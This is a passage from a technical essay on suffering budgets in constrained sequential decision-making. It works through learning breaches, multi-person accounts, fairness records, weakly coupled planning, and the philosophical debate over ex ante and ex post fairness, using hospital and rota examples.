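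The slope of Φ is the penalty per extra unit of overrun. It is zero while the patient is within the allowance, then rises steadily to Λ, where it stays once the overrun reaches W. Without this cap, the penalty for a single step could become very large in a long process, which would magnify the learner's errors. Yu and colleagues set the cap to at least twice the penalty per unit at which the requirement just holds, so the learner never gains by letting the overrun keep growing.

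Their learner also uses its observations efficiently by pooling them across patients with different running totals. It can do this because the course of an illness depends on the patient's condition and treatment, not on the total. Pooling also relies on the algorithm's assumption that the rewards and costs of every action are known and fixed, so that only the transition probabilities have to be learned.

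Yu and colleagues prove √T bounds for T steps on the final overrun and on the regret, which is the reward lost compared with the best stationary policy. In their ten simulations of 32,000 steps each, the overrun and regret grew more slowly than the number of steps. One earlier algorithm earned more reward than the benchmark by exceeding the allowance at a constant rate.

The earlier monthly choice between a strong and a mild treatment, with an allowance of 5, shows how little this guarantee limits the total. The strong treatment raises the overrun by 3 units of suffering and the mild one lowers it by 3. If we count 3 units of suffering as one unit of overrun and scale the benefits of 10 and 4 to 1 and 0.4, the algorithm's settings are Λ = 2 and W = √T. Choosing the strong treatment instead of the mild one adds 0.6 to the reward and 2 to the overrun, so the algorithm chooses the strong treatment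 until the penalty per unit of overrun reaches 0.3. With T = 10,000, this happens at an overrun of 15, or 45 units of suffering. With T = 1,000,000, it happens at 150, or 450 units. The total excess is ten times as large over the longer period, even though the average excess per month falls to a tenth.

The penalties also don't constrain the order of treatments. They add up to Φ of the final overrun, so a long run of strong treatments followed by a long run of mild ones incurs the same total penalty as alternating between them, provided both end with the same overrun. If the steps belong to different patients, mild treatment of one patient can offset excess suffering in another. The algorithm therefore controls a long-run average but sets no fixed limit on the suffering in any trajectory, and even its √T bound can fail with a small probability.

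### Who bears the breaches made while learning

A breach in a simulation harms nobody, but in a hospital each training run could be a different patient's care. If the methods of Jiang and colleagues needed 1,000 runs there, as they did on the grid, up to 1,000 patients would be treated before the policy met even its average limit. The patients who suffered from the early mistakes would not benefit from the finished policy.

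One of their rules would make this worse. To keep the policy from becoming too cautious, they reduce the penalty by 5%, down to a set minimum, whenever the highest total in a recent group of runs stays below the limit. After a series of patients who all stayed within their budgets, the hospital would therefore be less careful with the next ones.

Some breaches during learning are unnecessary. If a patient with 8 units left receives the strong treatment and suffers 8, the hospital learns, without anyone exceeding a budget, that this treatment can break any remaining budget below 8. A program that learns only from penalties may have to break the budget to learn this, and perhaps again for other conditions and remaining budgets.

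If the hospital knows every amount of suffering that each treatment can cause and every condition that can follow, it can avoid all breaches. It can calculate the least guaranteeable budget for each situation before treating anyone, because that calculation doesn't use the probabilities. It then tries only safe treatments while it learns their benefits and how often each outcome occurs. In the two-period example with a budget of 8, it would learn about the strong treatment only from patients whose first period was painless. It would never learn how other patients respond to that treatment, but it doesn't need to, because it could not give it to them within the budget.

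Without such knowledge, some patient has to be the first to suffer an unexpected harm. Suppose that a treatment causes one patient in 20 to exceed their budget. The hospital has to treat 59 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one breach, and on average about three of those patients will exceed their budgets. Sootla and colleagues note that methods that eliminate breaches usually need strong assumptions, such as partial knowledge of the system or a safe policy to start from.

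In 2024 McMahan and Zhu called learning without any violation an important open question. Two studies from 2026 address parts of it. Vignola and colleagues guarantee with high probability that the expected cost of every training episode stays within the limit, but they don't guarantee this for the actual cost. The method in *Beyond Hard Constraints* learns from recorded data, so learning puts no new patients at risk, but a rare harm appears in the records only if an earlier patient suffered it.

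## One account per person

A hospital that treats 100 patients has to keep 100 running totals. Keeping them is easy, since it takes only 100 numbers. Planning with them is much harder. If each total can take 101 values, from 0 to 100, the totals can combine in 101¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10²⁰⁰. With n patients, the augmented state becomes

$$(s^1, \dots, s^n,\; C^1, \dots, C^n),$$

which contains a condition and a running total for each of them. The theory carries over from one patient to many. McMahan and Zhu prove their results for a vector of budgets, so the conditions and the totals still contain everything relevant about the past, and the best policy still needs no lottery. But backward induction needs a value for every combination, and no computer can store 10²⁰⁰ values.

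The hospital can plan for each patient individually if the patients' illnesses develop independently, each treatment affects only one patient, and there is enough of every treatment for everyone. The joint problem then splits into 100 separate ones. With two possible conditions and 101 totals, each patient's table has 202 entries a month, and all the tables together have 20,200.

The combinations matter only when decisions about different people are linked, as when patients compete for the same beds or workers have to divide up unpleasant tasks. *Capacity-Aware Planning and Scheduling in Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) puts the limit of exact methods for such problems at a few dozen decision-makers. Rounding the totals helps less with each added account. For ten years of monthly decisions with B = 40 and a tolerated overrun of 1, one account needed at most 4,801 approximate totals.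 Two linked accounts can need about 23 million pairs, and three can need more than 10¹¹ triples.

### Burdens that someone has to bear

Suppose two workers share the clean-up of a contaminated building. Each task causes a known amount of suffering to the worker who does it and none to the other, and the employer must have every task done. Each worker has an every-trajectory budget of 5.

If the tasks cause suffering of 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, the employer can give the 3 and one of the 2s to one worker and the rest to the other, and both end with exactly 5. If the tasks cause 3, 3, 3 and 1, the sum is again 10, but no division gives both workers 5, because one of them has to do at least two of the tasks that cause 3 and ends with 6 or more.

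McMahan and Zhu use this kind of problem to prove that with two or more budgets, even finding a policy that keeps all of them is NP-hard. They start from the partition problem, a standard NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Each number becomes the burden of one period, and the decision-maker chooses which of two accounts it goes to. Each budget is half the sum of the list. The two final totals always add up to the sum of the list, so both stay within budget only if each is exactly half. Any policy that keeps both budgets therefore solves the partition problem.

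The hospital has one account, so it can find a safe policy by calculating the smallest budget it can guarantee, but with two accounts there is no single smallest budget. If four tasks cause suffering of 3, 3, 3 and 1, the employer can guarantee the two workers totals of 4 and 6, 3 and 7, 1 and 9, or 0 and 10, with either worker getting the larger amount. No pair is better for both workers than another, so a backward calculation has to keep them all. If the tasks instead cause suffering of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every way of dividing them gives a different pair, and the number of pairs doubles with each added task.

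Accepting less than the best benefit doesn't make the problem easier, because an algorithm guaranteed to achieve half of the best benefit must still return a policy that stays within the budgets, and finding any such policy is the hard part. McMahan and Zhu can still find policies efficiently if the number of accounts is small and fixed, burdens are not too large, and each total is allowed to slightly exceed its budget.

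The clean-up example is easy to solve because the amounts are small whole numbers and one worker's total determines the other's. The problem becomes hard when the amounts have many digits or there are many workers. With many workers, it is bin packing, the problem of fitting items into a limited number of boxes. Bin packing is NP-hard even if the amounts have few digits.

A simple rule gives each task to the worker with the lower total so far. If the tasks arrive in the order 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, both workers end up with a total of 5. If they arrive in the reverse order, one worker ends up with 4 and the other with 6. The employer therefore has to know which tasks are coming and plan for them.

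If some option never harms anyone, finding a safe policy is trivial, because the decision-maker can choose that option every time. For example, the employer might be able to leave any task undone or give it to a machine. With such an option, checking one step ahead is enough to stay safe, but finding the most beneficial safe policy is still at least as hard as for one account.

Expectation budgets also avoid the difficulty. If the employer tosses a coin to assign each of the tasks 3, 3, 3 and 1, both workers have an expected total of 5, although one of them will certainly end above 5.

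### Assessing what happens to a whole group

Alamdari and colleagues offer a general way to assess how a series of decisions affects several people. A status function turns each history into a vector with one entry per person, such as the number of doughnuts each child has had. An aggregation function then turns this vector into a single score. It might take the lowest entry, or multiply the entries together, which gives a measure called Nash welfare. The result depends on when one applies the score:

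- Long-term assessment uses only the vector at the end.
- Periodic assessment uses the vectors at regular intervals, such as every month.
- Anytime assessment uses the vector after every step.
- Bounded assessment uses the vectors at moments picked out by the history, such as after every dozen doughnuts.

Suppose we score the two vaccine-sharing plans by the gap between the countries' total doses. Both plans end with a gap of zero. If we assess the gap monthly, it is 20,000, 40,000, 20,000 and 0 doses when country A goes first, and zero every month when each country gets 10,000 doses a month.

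Budgets fit into this scheme if the status vector contains the running totals, the score is 1 when every total is within its budget and 0 otherwise, and the lowest score over time counts. Long-term assessment then tests the every-trajectory budget for the whole group, and anytime assessment tests the anytime budget. Alamdari and colleagues score a policy by its average over trajectories, which here is the probability that everyone stays within budget, so only a score of 1 guarantees that everyone does. A small risk for each person can add up to a large risk for the group. If each of 100 patients independently has a 1% chance of exceeding the budget, the chance that nobody does is 37%.

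Reducing the vector to one number at each moment loses information about who is worse off. A disadvantage that alternates between two people may get the same score as one that always falls on the same person. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also consider adding up the differences between each person's status and the group's mean over time. A separate budget for each person avoids this problem, because one person's low total can't make up for another's breach.

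### When a finite record is enough

If decisions continue without end, a complete record of the past grows without limit. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite record can replace it exactly when the status function takes only finitely many values and, for each value, a finite automaton can recognise the histories that lead to it. A finite automaton is a device with a fixed number of internal settings that reads a history one step at a time and updates its setting after each step.

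The condition is sufficient because the decision-maker can run one automaton for each value in parallel and use their settings as the record. It is also necessary because, if a finite record determines the status, that record and the current state together work as such an automaton.

A count of everything a person has ever received fails the condition because it can take infinitely many values. A quantity with only a few values can also fail. Whether two children have had equally many doughnuts is a yes-or-no question, but keeping the answer up to date requires knowing how far ahead one child is. That lead can be any number, so a finite record cannot track it.

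A finite record is enough to track whether a person has exceeded a budget if suffering comes in whole numbers and is never negative. For a budget of 5, the record needs seven possible values: the totals from 0 to 5, and "over". The size of the excess doesn't need recording, because a breach is permanent. If relief can subtract from the total without limit, the total can fall arbitrarily far below zero, and an anytime budget over endless care generally needs an unlimited record.

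A finite record may still be enormous. With seven entries per person, 100 people need 7¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁸⁴.

### Learning from one record about others

Alamdari and colleagues also propose a learning method, FairQCM, that uses each observation many times. It builds on Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is in each state and adjusts the estimate after every step. After a real step, FairQCM computes what the new record and the reward would have been if the old record had been different, and learns from these imagined steps too. As with the pooled observations of Yu and colleagues, this works because the record doesn't influence what happens next in the world.

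A hospital could use this to avoid some unnecessary budget breaches while the program learns. When a patient with 8 units of budget left suffers 8 from the strong treatment, the program also learns to avoid that treatment for patients in the same condition who have less left.

The simplest version of FairQCM, which uses a table of estimates, converges to the best policy with probability one under the usual conditions for Q-learning. One condition is that the program keeps trying every action in every augmented state, though simulated tries count. The program must also choose the alternative records before the result of the action is known. If it simulated alternatives only after winning a lottery, it would overestimate the chance of winning.

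In their main experiment, a shop bakes one doughnut in each of 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter with probability 80%, and the server chooses which one gets the doughnut. If that customer is absent, the doughnut is wasted. The reward is based on Nash welfare, so it is higher when the doughnuts are shared more evenly. There are about 97 million possible combinations of doughnut counts for the five customers, but training lasted only 1,000 episodes, or 100,000 steps, so a learner sees very few of them.

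Alamdari and colleagues compared FairQCM with learners that stored the full counts, the counts minus the lowest one, or counts that reset to zero whenever all customers were equal. Another learner kept no explicit record but used a recurrent neural network, which can learn to retain information about the past. FairQCM achieved the highest Nash welfare, but its training batches were 32 times as large as those of the learners with explicit records, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

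In the lending experiment, a bank chooses one of four applicants in each of 40 steps. Two belong to group A and start with a 50% chance of repaying, and two belong to group B and start with a 90% chance. Repaying a loan raises an applicant's chance by 10 percentage points and defaulting lowers it by the same amount, within limits. The bank must make a profit of at least 10% while keeping the numbers of loans to the two groups as equal as possible. All the methods made the required profit, and FairQCM kept the numbers of loans closest to equal.

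FairQCM's record in this experiment contained only the difference between the groups. The bank could give one applicant 20 loans and the other member of the group none without affecting the score. If the loans were painful treatments, such a record would not protect any individual.

### Letting the past fade

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, object that full records make learning impractical when decisions continue for a long time. Suppose that each person receives between 0 and $u_{\max}$ per step, and the program rounds totals to multiples of Δ. The totals after step t (counting from 0) then need at least

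$$\left\lceil \frac{(t+1)\,u_{\max}}{\Delta} \right\rceil$$

levels per person. This number grows in proportion to time, and for n people it has to be raised to the power n.

Their solution is to let past amounts fade. In each step, the program multiplies the old record Z by a factor γ below 1 before adding the new amount u:

$$Z_t = \gamma Z_{t-1} + u_t \;\le\; \frac{u_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The bound holds however long the process lasts. With amounts of suffering of up to 10 a month and Δ = 1, tracking full totals for ten years takes 1,200 levels per person, while tracking a faded total with γ = 0.9 takes 100. At that rate, an amount loses half its weight in about 6.6 months. Kumar and Yeoh justify the fading with research suggesting that people give less weight to distant events when they judge fairness.

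Kumar and Yeoh tested the idea on ten simulated people who compete for two items at each step. Most people's need for an item varies randomly between 0 and 1, but two people always have needs above 0.8, so a program that only satisfied the greatest needs would repeatedly favour them. Kumar and Yeoh trained a standard learning algorithm with full totals, with faded totals and with no record. The episodes lasted from 100 to 10,000 steps, and they repeated each configuration ten times.

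With full totals, the program learned to share the items fairly in episodes of up to 500 steps, but its performance collapsed in longer ones. At 10,000 steps it was no fairer than the program without a record. Programs with suitably faded totals remained fair. Kumar and Yeoh measured fairness by the true totals in every case, so in the longer episodes the programs with faded totals produced more equal true totals than the program with full totals.

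This is evidence about how fast the programs learn, not about what full records can achieve. Every program trained for one million steps, which is 10,000 episodes of 100 steps but only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps. Kumar and Yeoh report that some of the weaker programs seemed to be catching up at the end, and they accept that full totals might work with enough training. They didn't test a record of the differences between people, like the one in the lending experiment. Such a record stays small as long as the program shares fairly.

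### Why fading doesn't suit a lifetime budget

A faded total can stay below a cap while the true total grows without limit. With γ = 0.9 and a cap of 40, a patient can suffer 4 units every month forever, because the faded total never exceeds 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. After ten years the true total is 480, and after twenty it is 960.

The hospital could set a lower cap L on the faded total to protect a true budget B. Since each period's suffering is $c_t = Z_t - \gamma Z_{t-1}$, the true total over H periods is

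$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t = Z_H + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{H-1} Z_t \;\le\; L\,\big[1 + (1-\gamma)(H-1)\big].$$

For ten years of monthly decisions with γ = 0.9, the factor in brackets is 12.9. To guarantee a true total of at most 40, the hospital would need a cap of about 3.1. That cap would rule out even a single intensive course with suffering of 5, although the true budget allows eight.

Fading solves a problem that hardly arises with a budget. Kumar and Yeoh consider totals that may grow forever, but a budget caps the total. If suffering is measured in whole numbers and B = 40, one person has 41 permitted totals, however long care lasts. A longer period still requires more monthly tables and, if the hospital rounds suffering, a finer unit.

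Fading the records does not stop the number of combinations from growing with the number of people. With 100 levels per person, the faded records of 100 people have 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ combinations, about as many as the full totals at the start of this section.

### Solving each person's problem separately

A better way to deal with many people is to treat each person's problem separately. *Asymptotically Optimal Policies for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes the structure that makes this possible. Each person's condition develops independently once the decision-maker has chosen the actions, and the problems are linked only by a limit on the total resources those actions use, such as the number of beds.

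The hospital replaces this limit with a price, as it could do with an expectation budget. Let $m_t$ be the number of beds in period t and $\lambda_t$ the price of using one. Each patient i now has a separate problem, which is to get the most expected benefit after paying for beds. If $V^i(\lambda)$ is the value of that problem, the value of the whole relaxed problem is

$$L(\lambda) = \sum_t \lambda_t m_t + \sum_i V^i(\lambda).$$

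*Weakly Coupled Deep Q-Networks* (2023) gives this decomposition for discounted problems and notes that the relaxed value is never below the true one. This is because a policy that never exceeds the number of beds incurs penalties no larger than the amount the first sum adds back. The hospital then looks for the penalty rates that minimise L.

Each patient's problem can include that patient's running total of suffering. The hospital still removes every treatment that could exceed the patient's budget, so the budget remains a strict limit. Only bed use carries a penalty. The calculation needs one table per patient instead of one table for all combinations.

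For example, suppose that 100 patients go through the earlier two-period treatment with a suffering budget of 8, and that the strong treatment needs one of 40 beds. Only patients with a painless first period, about half of the 100, can have the strong treatment. It brings them 6 more units of benefit than the mild treatment, so they want a bed if the price is below 6. The relaxed value is lowest, at 640, when the price is 6. At this price eligible patients are indifferent between the two treatments, and the hospital can give each of them a bed with probability 0.8, which uses 40 beds on average.

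But the actual number varies, and there is a 46% chance that more than 40 patients will draw a bed. The hospital can correct this by filling the 40 beds with eligible patients and giving everyone else the mild treatment. The mean benefit is then about 639.8, so almost no benefit is lost, and no patient exceeds 8.

Dividing the beds in advance would also separate the patients' problems. Dolgov and Durfee (2006), in *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences*, study resources that the planner allocates once, before anyone acts, so the state does not have to include them. Their algorithm took minutes to solve problems that would otherwise have required comparing up to 2¹⁰⁰ bundles. But a fixed allocation cannot respond to what happens later. If the hospital reserves the 40 beds for 40 named patients before period 1, only about 20 of those patients will be able to use one,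 and the mean benefit falls to 520.

*An Auction-based Coordination Strategy for Task-Constrained Multi-Agent Stochastic Planning with Submodular Rewards* (2022) describes another approach, due to Boutilier and colleagues. The planner solves each person's problem for every possible share of the resource, then divides the resource using these solutions. The computation grows with the number of possible shares, and a central planner has to divide the resource.

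### Which limits then hold only on average

Pricing a shared resource weakens the limit on it. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) explains that this relaxation replaces a strict limit on joint actions with a limit on an expected amount, which makes the problem a constrained MDP. With one price for the whole period of care, the hospital may control only average use over time, as in *Deep reinforcement learning for weakly coupled MDP's with continuous actions* (2024). A separate price for each month lets it keep expected use within the limit every month, but actual use may still be higher.

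| Method | Personal suffering budgets | Limit on the shared resource |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for all combinations | Kept on every trajectory | Kept on every trajectory |
| Put a price on the resource | Kept if the hospital can carry out every patient's plan | Kept on average |
| Put prices on the resource and on suffering | Kept on average | Kept on average |
| Divide the resource in advance | Kept if each share is large enough | Kept, but part may go unused |

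The condition in the second row matters when the resource that protects patients is scarce. Suppose that beds are plentiful, but the mild treatment needs a specialist nurse, and there are 50 nurses for the 100 patients. Patients who have a painful first period need the mild treatment to stay within 8. On average, 50 patients are in this position, so the relaxed problem has a solution in which every patient stays within budget. But there is a 46% chance that more than 50 patients will need a nurse, and some of them will then exceed 8. With 60 nurses, the chance of a shortage is 1.8%. To guarantee every patient's budget, the hospital would need 100 nurses, because all the patients might have a painful first period.

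The same problem arises for tasks that someone has to do. If three workers each independently take on a shift with probability 1/3, one worker turns up on average, but there is a 30% chance that nobody does. The employer then has to assign the shift to someone, but there may be no worker with enough budget left. Prices therefore only postpone the difficulty of dividing unavoidable burdens until the employer has to combine the separate plans into one schedule.

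As a group grows, the variation becomes smaller relative to its size. *Weakly-Coupled Multi-Action Restless Bandits* (2026) proves that such systems approach a predictable course as they grow. In the bed example, the number of patients who draw a bed has a standard deviation of about 5, or 12% of the 40 beds. With 10,000 patients and 4,000 beds, it is about 49, or 1.2%. This makes the hospital's overall benefit more predictable, but the average number of patients who draw a bed that isn't there rises from about 2 to about 20. If these were patients who needed a nurse to stay within their budgets, more people would exceed their budgets in the larger hospital, though they would be a smaller share of all patients.

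*Optimizing Treatment Allocation to Maximize the Health of a Population* (Adelman, Olivares-Nadal and Xie, 2026) uses prices to choose patients for a treatment with few places, such as a programme in which nurses and social workers support vulnerable people. Its rule scores each patient on the long-term effect of treatment and selects those above a threshold. At the longest horizon tested in simulations based on US Medicare and Medicaid data, the rule produced over 1,500 more days at home per year per 1,000 patients than a rule that ignored later effects.

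Their model tracks the distribution of characteristics in the population instead of individual patients. It limits the number of places only in expectation. It also caps the mortality rate, so that the policy's goal can't be met by letting too many patients die, but this cap doesn't protect any particular patient. To combine this approach with personal suffering budgets, a hospital would have to include each patient's running total of suffering among the characteristics and check it before every treatment.

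## Lotteries over suffering: fairness before and after the draw

Two workers share a duty that one of them must do each day for ten days. Whoever is on duty suffers one unit that day, and the other suffers nothing. Each worker has a budget of 5 units. The employer can draw up the rota in three ways.

| Rota | Expected total for each worker | Mean of the higher total | Chance that someone exceeds 5 |
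|---|---|---|---|
| One coin toss decides all ten days | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| A coin toss every day | 5 | 6.2 | 0.75 |
| Alternate days | 5 | 5 | 0 |

With a daily coin flip, someone exceeds 5 unless each worker gets exactly five days. This split occurs in 252 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences, so the probability that someone exceeds 5 is 772/1,024, or about 0.75.

All three rotas meet an expectation budget of 5 for both workers, but only alternation meets the every-trajectory budget. Whether the single coin toss is fair depends on whether fairness concerns people's prospects before the draw (the "ex ante" view) or the totals they end up with (the "ex post" view).

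### Judging prospects before the draw

A classic example comes from Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations* (working paper 2009, journal article 2010) gives a numerical version. A prize worth 4 can go straight to Ann, or a coin can decide whether Ann or Bob gets it. Either way, one person ends with 4 and the other with 0, so anyone who looks only at the final distribution must be indifferent. Diamond thinks the coin is better because it gives Bob a chance.

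In the rota, assigning all ten days to one worker outright gives totals of 10 and 0, as does the single coin toss. An every-trajectory budget of 5 forbids both policies, and a budget of 10 allows both. An expectation budget of 5 allows only the coin toss, because outright assignment gives one worker an expected total of 10.

One reply is to keep judging only outcomes but describe them more fully. According to Fleurbaey, the philosopher John Broome holds that fairness can be part of each person's utility. Losing after a fair draw is then a better outcome than losing without one, so someone who judges only outcomes can also prefer the coin. To apply this to the rota, the employer would have to record more than 10 units of suffering for a worker who never had a chance.

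Critics of the ex ante view also ask why one toss should be enough. Once Ann has won, Bob's expected prize is 0, so another toss would make their prospects equal again, and the same is true after every toss. Fleurbaey reports that Epstein and Segal answer this by letting the decision depend on the past, so that nobody owes Bob a second toss because he has already had his chance. Fairness before the draw therefore requires a record too, since the employer must remember that the draw took place.

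Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues for the ex ante view from contractualism. On this moral theory, developed by T. M. Scanlon, an action is right if one can justify it to each person affected, and many small benefits cannot add up to outweigh one person's serious complaint. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's argument with the following case. A virus will kill a million children. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others. The argument has four steps:

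1. If Ann were the only child, we should do what is best for her given the odds. With full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0, the first vaccine is worth 8 to her and the second 9.99.
2. The same comparison holds for every other child.
3. If we choose the second vaccine, we can justify the choice to every child, even those who die, by saying that it was in that child's own best interest when we made it.
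4. We cannot say this of the first vaccine, so we should choose the second, although we expect about 1,000 children to die.

An every-trajectory budget that counted death as a breach would forbid the second vaccine. Frick's argument instead supports limiting each person's expected harm, with a separate expectation budget for each person rather than one for the group's average. But if a painful treatment is worth its expected suffering to the patient who undergoes it, the argument favours giving it even if it exceeds that budget. The budget is easier to justify when one person suffers for the benefit of others.

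In the rota, each worker's expected total is 5 under all three methods, so Frick's argument gives no reason to prefer one. If one person working alone could finish in nine days, because no time is lost in handing over, the single coin toss would give each worker an expected total of 4.5, compared with 5 under alternation. The toss would then be in both workers' interest before the draw, but one of them would end up with 9.

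### Judging how lives turn out

Fleurbaey objects that an option can be acceptable on the ex ante view even when every possible result is bad on that same view. In his example, climate change will either harm the low latitudes and benefit the high latitudes or do the reverse. Either way, the final distribution of well-being is much worse than it would be without climate change. But if each person might be among the winners, nobody's expected well-being may fall, in which case climate change is harmless on the ex ante view.

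Fleurbaey's argument rests on a dominance principle that one option is worse than another if it leads to a worse result in every possible case. He defends it by imagining an adviser who shares our values and already knows which case is true. The adviser would recommend the same option in every case, so we know the advice without asking and should follow it. An employer who thinks totals of 9 and 0 are worse than 5 and 5, whoever gets the 9, should therefore not toss the coin.

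A defender of the coin can deny that the results are worse. As Broome's reply suggests, the 9 may be acceptable if it came from a fair draw that both workers preferred beforehand. The principle rules out the coin only for someone who still finds the result worse after taking the draw into account.

The dominance principle also doesn't establish a strict cap. Fleurbaey combines it with a second requirement, that we should go by people's expected well-being when everyone is sure to share the same fate. Suppose one treatment has an equal chance of causing every patient 0 suffering or every patient 12, while another causes every patient 7. If well-being falls in proportion to suffering, this requirement favours the first treatment, with its mean of 6, but an every-trajectory budget of 8 forbids it.

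Together, Fleurbaey's requirements lead to a measure called the expected equally distributed equivalent. For each possible result, one finds the amount of suffering that would be just as bad if everyone had the same, and then takes the mean over all results. One way to express a dislike of unequal totals is to square them before averaging, so that totals of a and b are as bad as

$$\sqrt{\frac{a^2+b^2}{2}}$$

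for each worker. In the ten-day rota, alternation then scores 5, daily coins 5.24 and the single toss 7.07. With nine days of work for one person, the single toss scores 6.36, which is still worse than alternation. This measure penalises unequal totals but would accept them for a large enough benefit. An every-trajectory budget needs the further premise that no benefit justifies taking someone past B.

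Rüger argues against Frick's view from within contractualism. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, which kills the person inside, or at the 25 others, which permanently disfigures those hostages and lowers the well-being of each from 10 to 9.5. If you can see who is in the ordinary box, contractualism requires you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 when he shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 when he shoots at the others, so Frick's view allows one hostage to die.

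Rüger sees no reason why opaque glass should matter, since it doesn't change what anyone will suffer. The result also depends on the number of heavy boxes, which means that many small harms outweigh a death, an outcome contractualism was meant to prevent. Frick accepts that numbers can matter in this way, because they affect each individual's prospects. He calls this counting the numbers without aggregating.

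Expectation budgets depend on information in the same way. Suppose a treatment causes suffering of 800 in the one patient in 100 who carries a certain gene, and none in the others. An untested patient's expected total is 8, so the hospital can treat everyone under an expectation budget of 8. If it tests them first, the carriers' expected total is 800, and it must not treat them. The hospital could therefore keep its promise by choosing not to test. Frick would excuse it from testing if the test were very expensive, but not if it were cheap.

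Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes to count objective chances instead of what the decision-maker knows. In one case he discusses, a cloud of dust over California will kill the one resident in forty million who has a genetic predisposition. This person already faces certain death and can object to it, even though nobody knows who they are. In another, a truly random roulette wheel selects the victim. Before the wheel spins, nobody's risk is higher than one in forty million, and Steuwer considers the risk permissible. On his view, the hospital has to count the gene carriers' expected total as 800 whether it tests them or not, but a genuinely random draw for the rota would remain acceptable.

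Steuwer also considers how an ex post view should handle harm that may not happen. He suggests imagining the complaint of whoever turns out worst off and reducing it by the chance that even this person escapes harm. In the rota, that person is certain to exceed 5 under the single toss, has a 75% chance of doing so under daily coins, and never does under alternation. The ex post view therefore ranks alternation first, daily coins second and the single toss last, although each worker's expected total is the same under all three.

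An every-trajectory budget makes no such reduction, however unlikely the breach. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the resulting dilemma. If people can object on the basis of actual outcomes, the risks that most public policy creates become hard to justify. If they can object only to expected outcomes, contractualism becomes hard to distinguish from adding up costs and benefits. Limiting each person's chance of a breach is a middle option, but someone has to choose the limit.

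### When a rota can be fair in both ways

If two workers split eleven days of duty, one has to do at least six. If they alternate and a coin toss decides who starts, each has an expected total of 5.5 days and neither does more than 6. This rota therefore meets an expectation budget of 5.5 and an every-trajectory budget of 6, and no rota can meet a lower budget of either kind for both workers.

The same method works whenever several plans keep everyone within an every-trajectory budget and bring the same benefit. The employer can draw lots between them without risking a breach. The derandomisation lemma implies that the employer doesn't need a lottery to get the most benefit, but a lottery can still equalise people's prospects without reducing the benefit.

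This depends on being able to divide the burden. If a single task causes 10 units of suffering to whoever does it, the employer can toss a coin to give the workers equal prospects, but one of them will still end with 10, so the employer can be fair only before the draw.

### After the first bad outcome

In the two-period example with a budget of 8, the coin-flip policy leaves a patient who has already suffered 6 with an expected total of 11. The hospital could still keep the total at 8 by giving the mild treatment, and it has to decide whether its promise requires doing so.

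The hospital can defend the coin by arguing that the patient accepted the whole plan, including the chance of this result, and can no more call it off than someone who has lost a bet. Dropping the plan whenever the first period is painful can also make the plan less attractive at the start. With an expectation budget of 10, for example, always sparing patients who had a painful first period lowers the mean benefit from 9 to 7.

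The patient can reply that a lost bet is already settled, but the second treatment is still to come. The hospital's average stays at 8 only because other patients had a painless first period, which doesn't help this patient. The bet analogy also requires that the patient agreed to the plan, and a worker who was simply put on a rota did not. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices should be compensated. If a fair chance beforehand settles everything, the person who loses has no further claim.

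A more general objection to limits on averages is that they can violate Bellman's principle of optimality. Haviv (1996) raised it in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, and Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) reproduce his example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. In terms of patients, half turn out to have an illness with bad days 20% of the time, whatever the hospital does. The others can have treatment a, which brings a benefit of 10 a day and few bad days, or treatment b, which brings 20 a day and bad days 10% of the time. The expected share of bad days may be at most 12.5%.

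With treatment b the expected share is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%, so the hospital must use treatment a. But if it had first met the patient after the diagnosis, it would have chosen b, because 10% is within the limit. The plan that was best at the start is therefore no longer best once the diagnosis is known, contrary to Bellman's principle. The patient misses out on the better treatment because of an illness they turned out not to have.

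Chong and colleagues reply that the plan is still optimal if the limit changes along the way. After the favourable diagnosis, the remaining limit is 5%, because 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%, and treatment a is the best treatment within that limit. In the two-period example, the coin flip likewise amounts to a limit of 11 after a painful first period and 5 after a painless one, which average 8.

They don't find this answer entirely satisfactory, and give another example of how loose such a limit can become. Someone wants to keep the expected share of time spent without money to at most 30%. Without a lottery win, the best permitted plan leads to a share of 20%. The unused 10 percentage points then allow more time without money in the rare case of a win. If the chance of winning is less than one in eleven, the best policy is to squander the winnings, since even complete ruin would hardly affect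 the average. Similarly, if 99% of patients have a total suffering of 7, an expectation budget of 8 can allow the remaining 1% an average of 107.

Haviv proposes requiring that the limit hold with probability one. A plan that meets this requirement at the start also meets it in every situation that follows. But in his example no plan can meet it, because half the patients have bad days 20% of the time whatever the hospital does. Chong and colleagues therefore suggest limiting only what the decisions can affect. The hospital could then leave the untreatable illness out of the calculation and give the other patients treatment b.

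This removes the inconsistency, but it also changes what the budget protects. In the two-period example, the hospital cannot affect the suffering of 0 or 6 in period 1. If this suffering doesn't count, a budget of 8 allows the strong treatment for everyone, and half of all patients end with a total of 14.

### Imposing the limit again at every step

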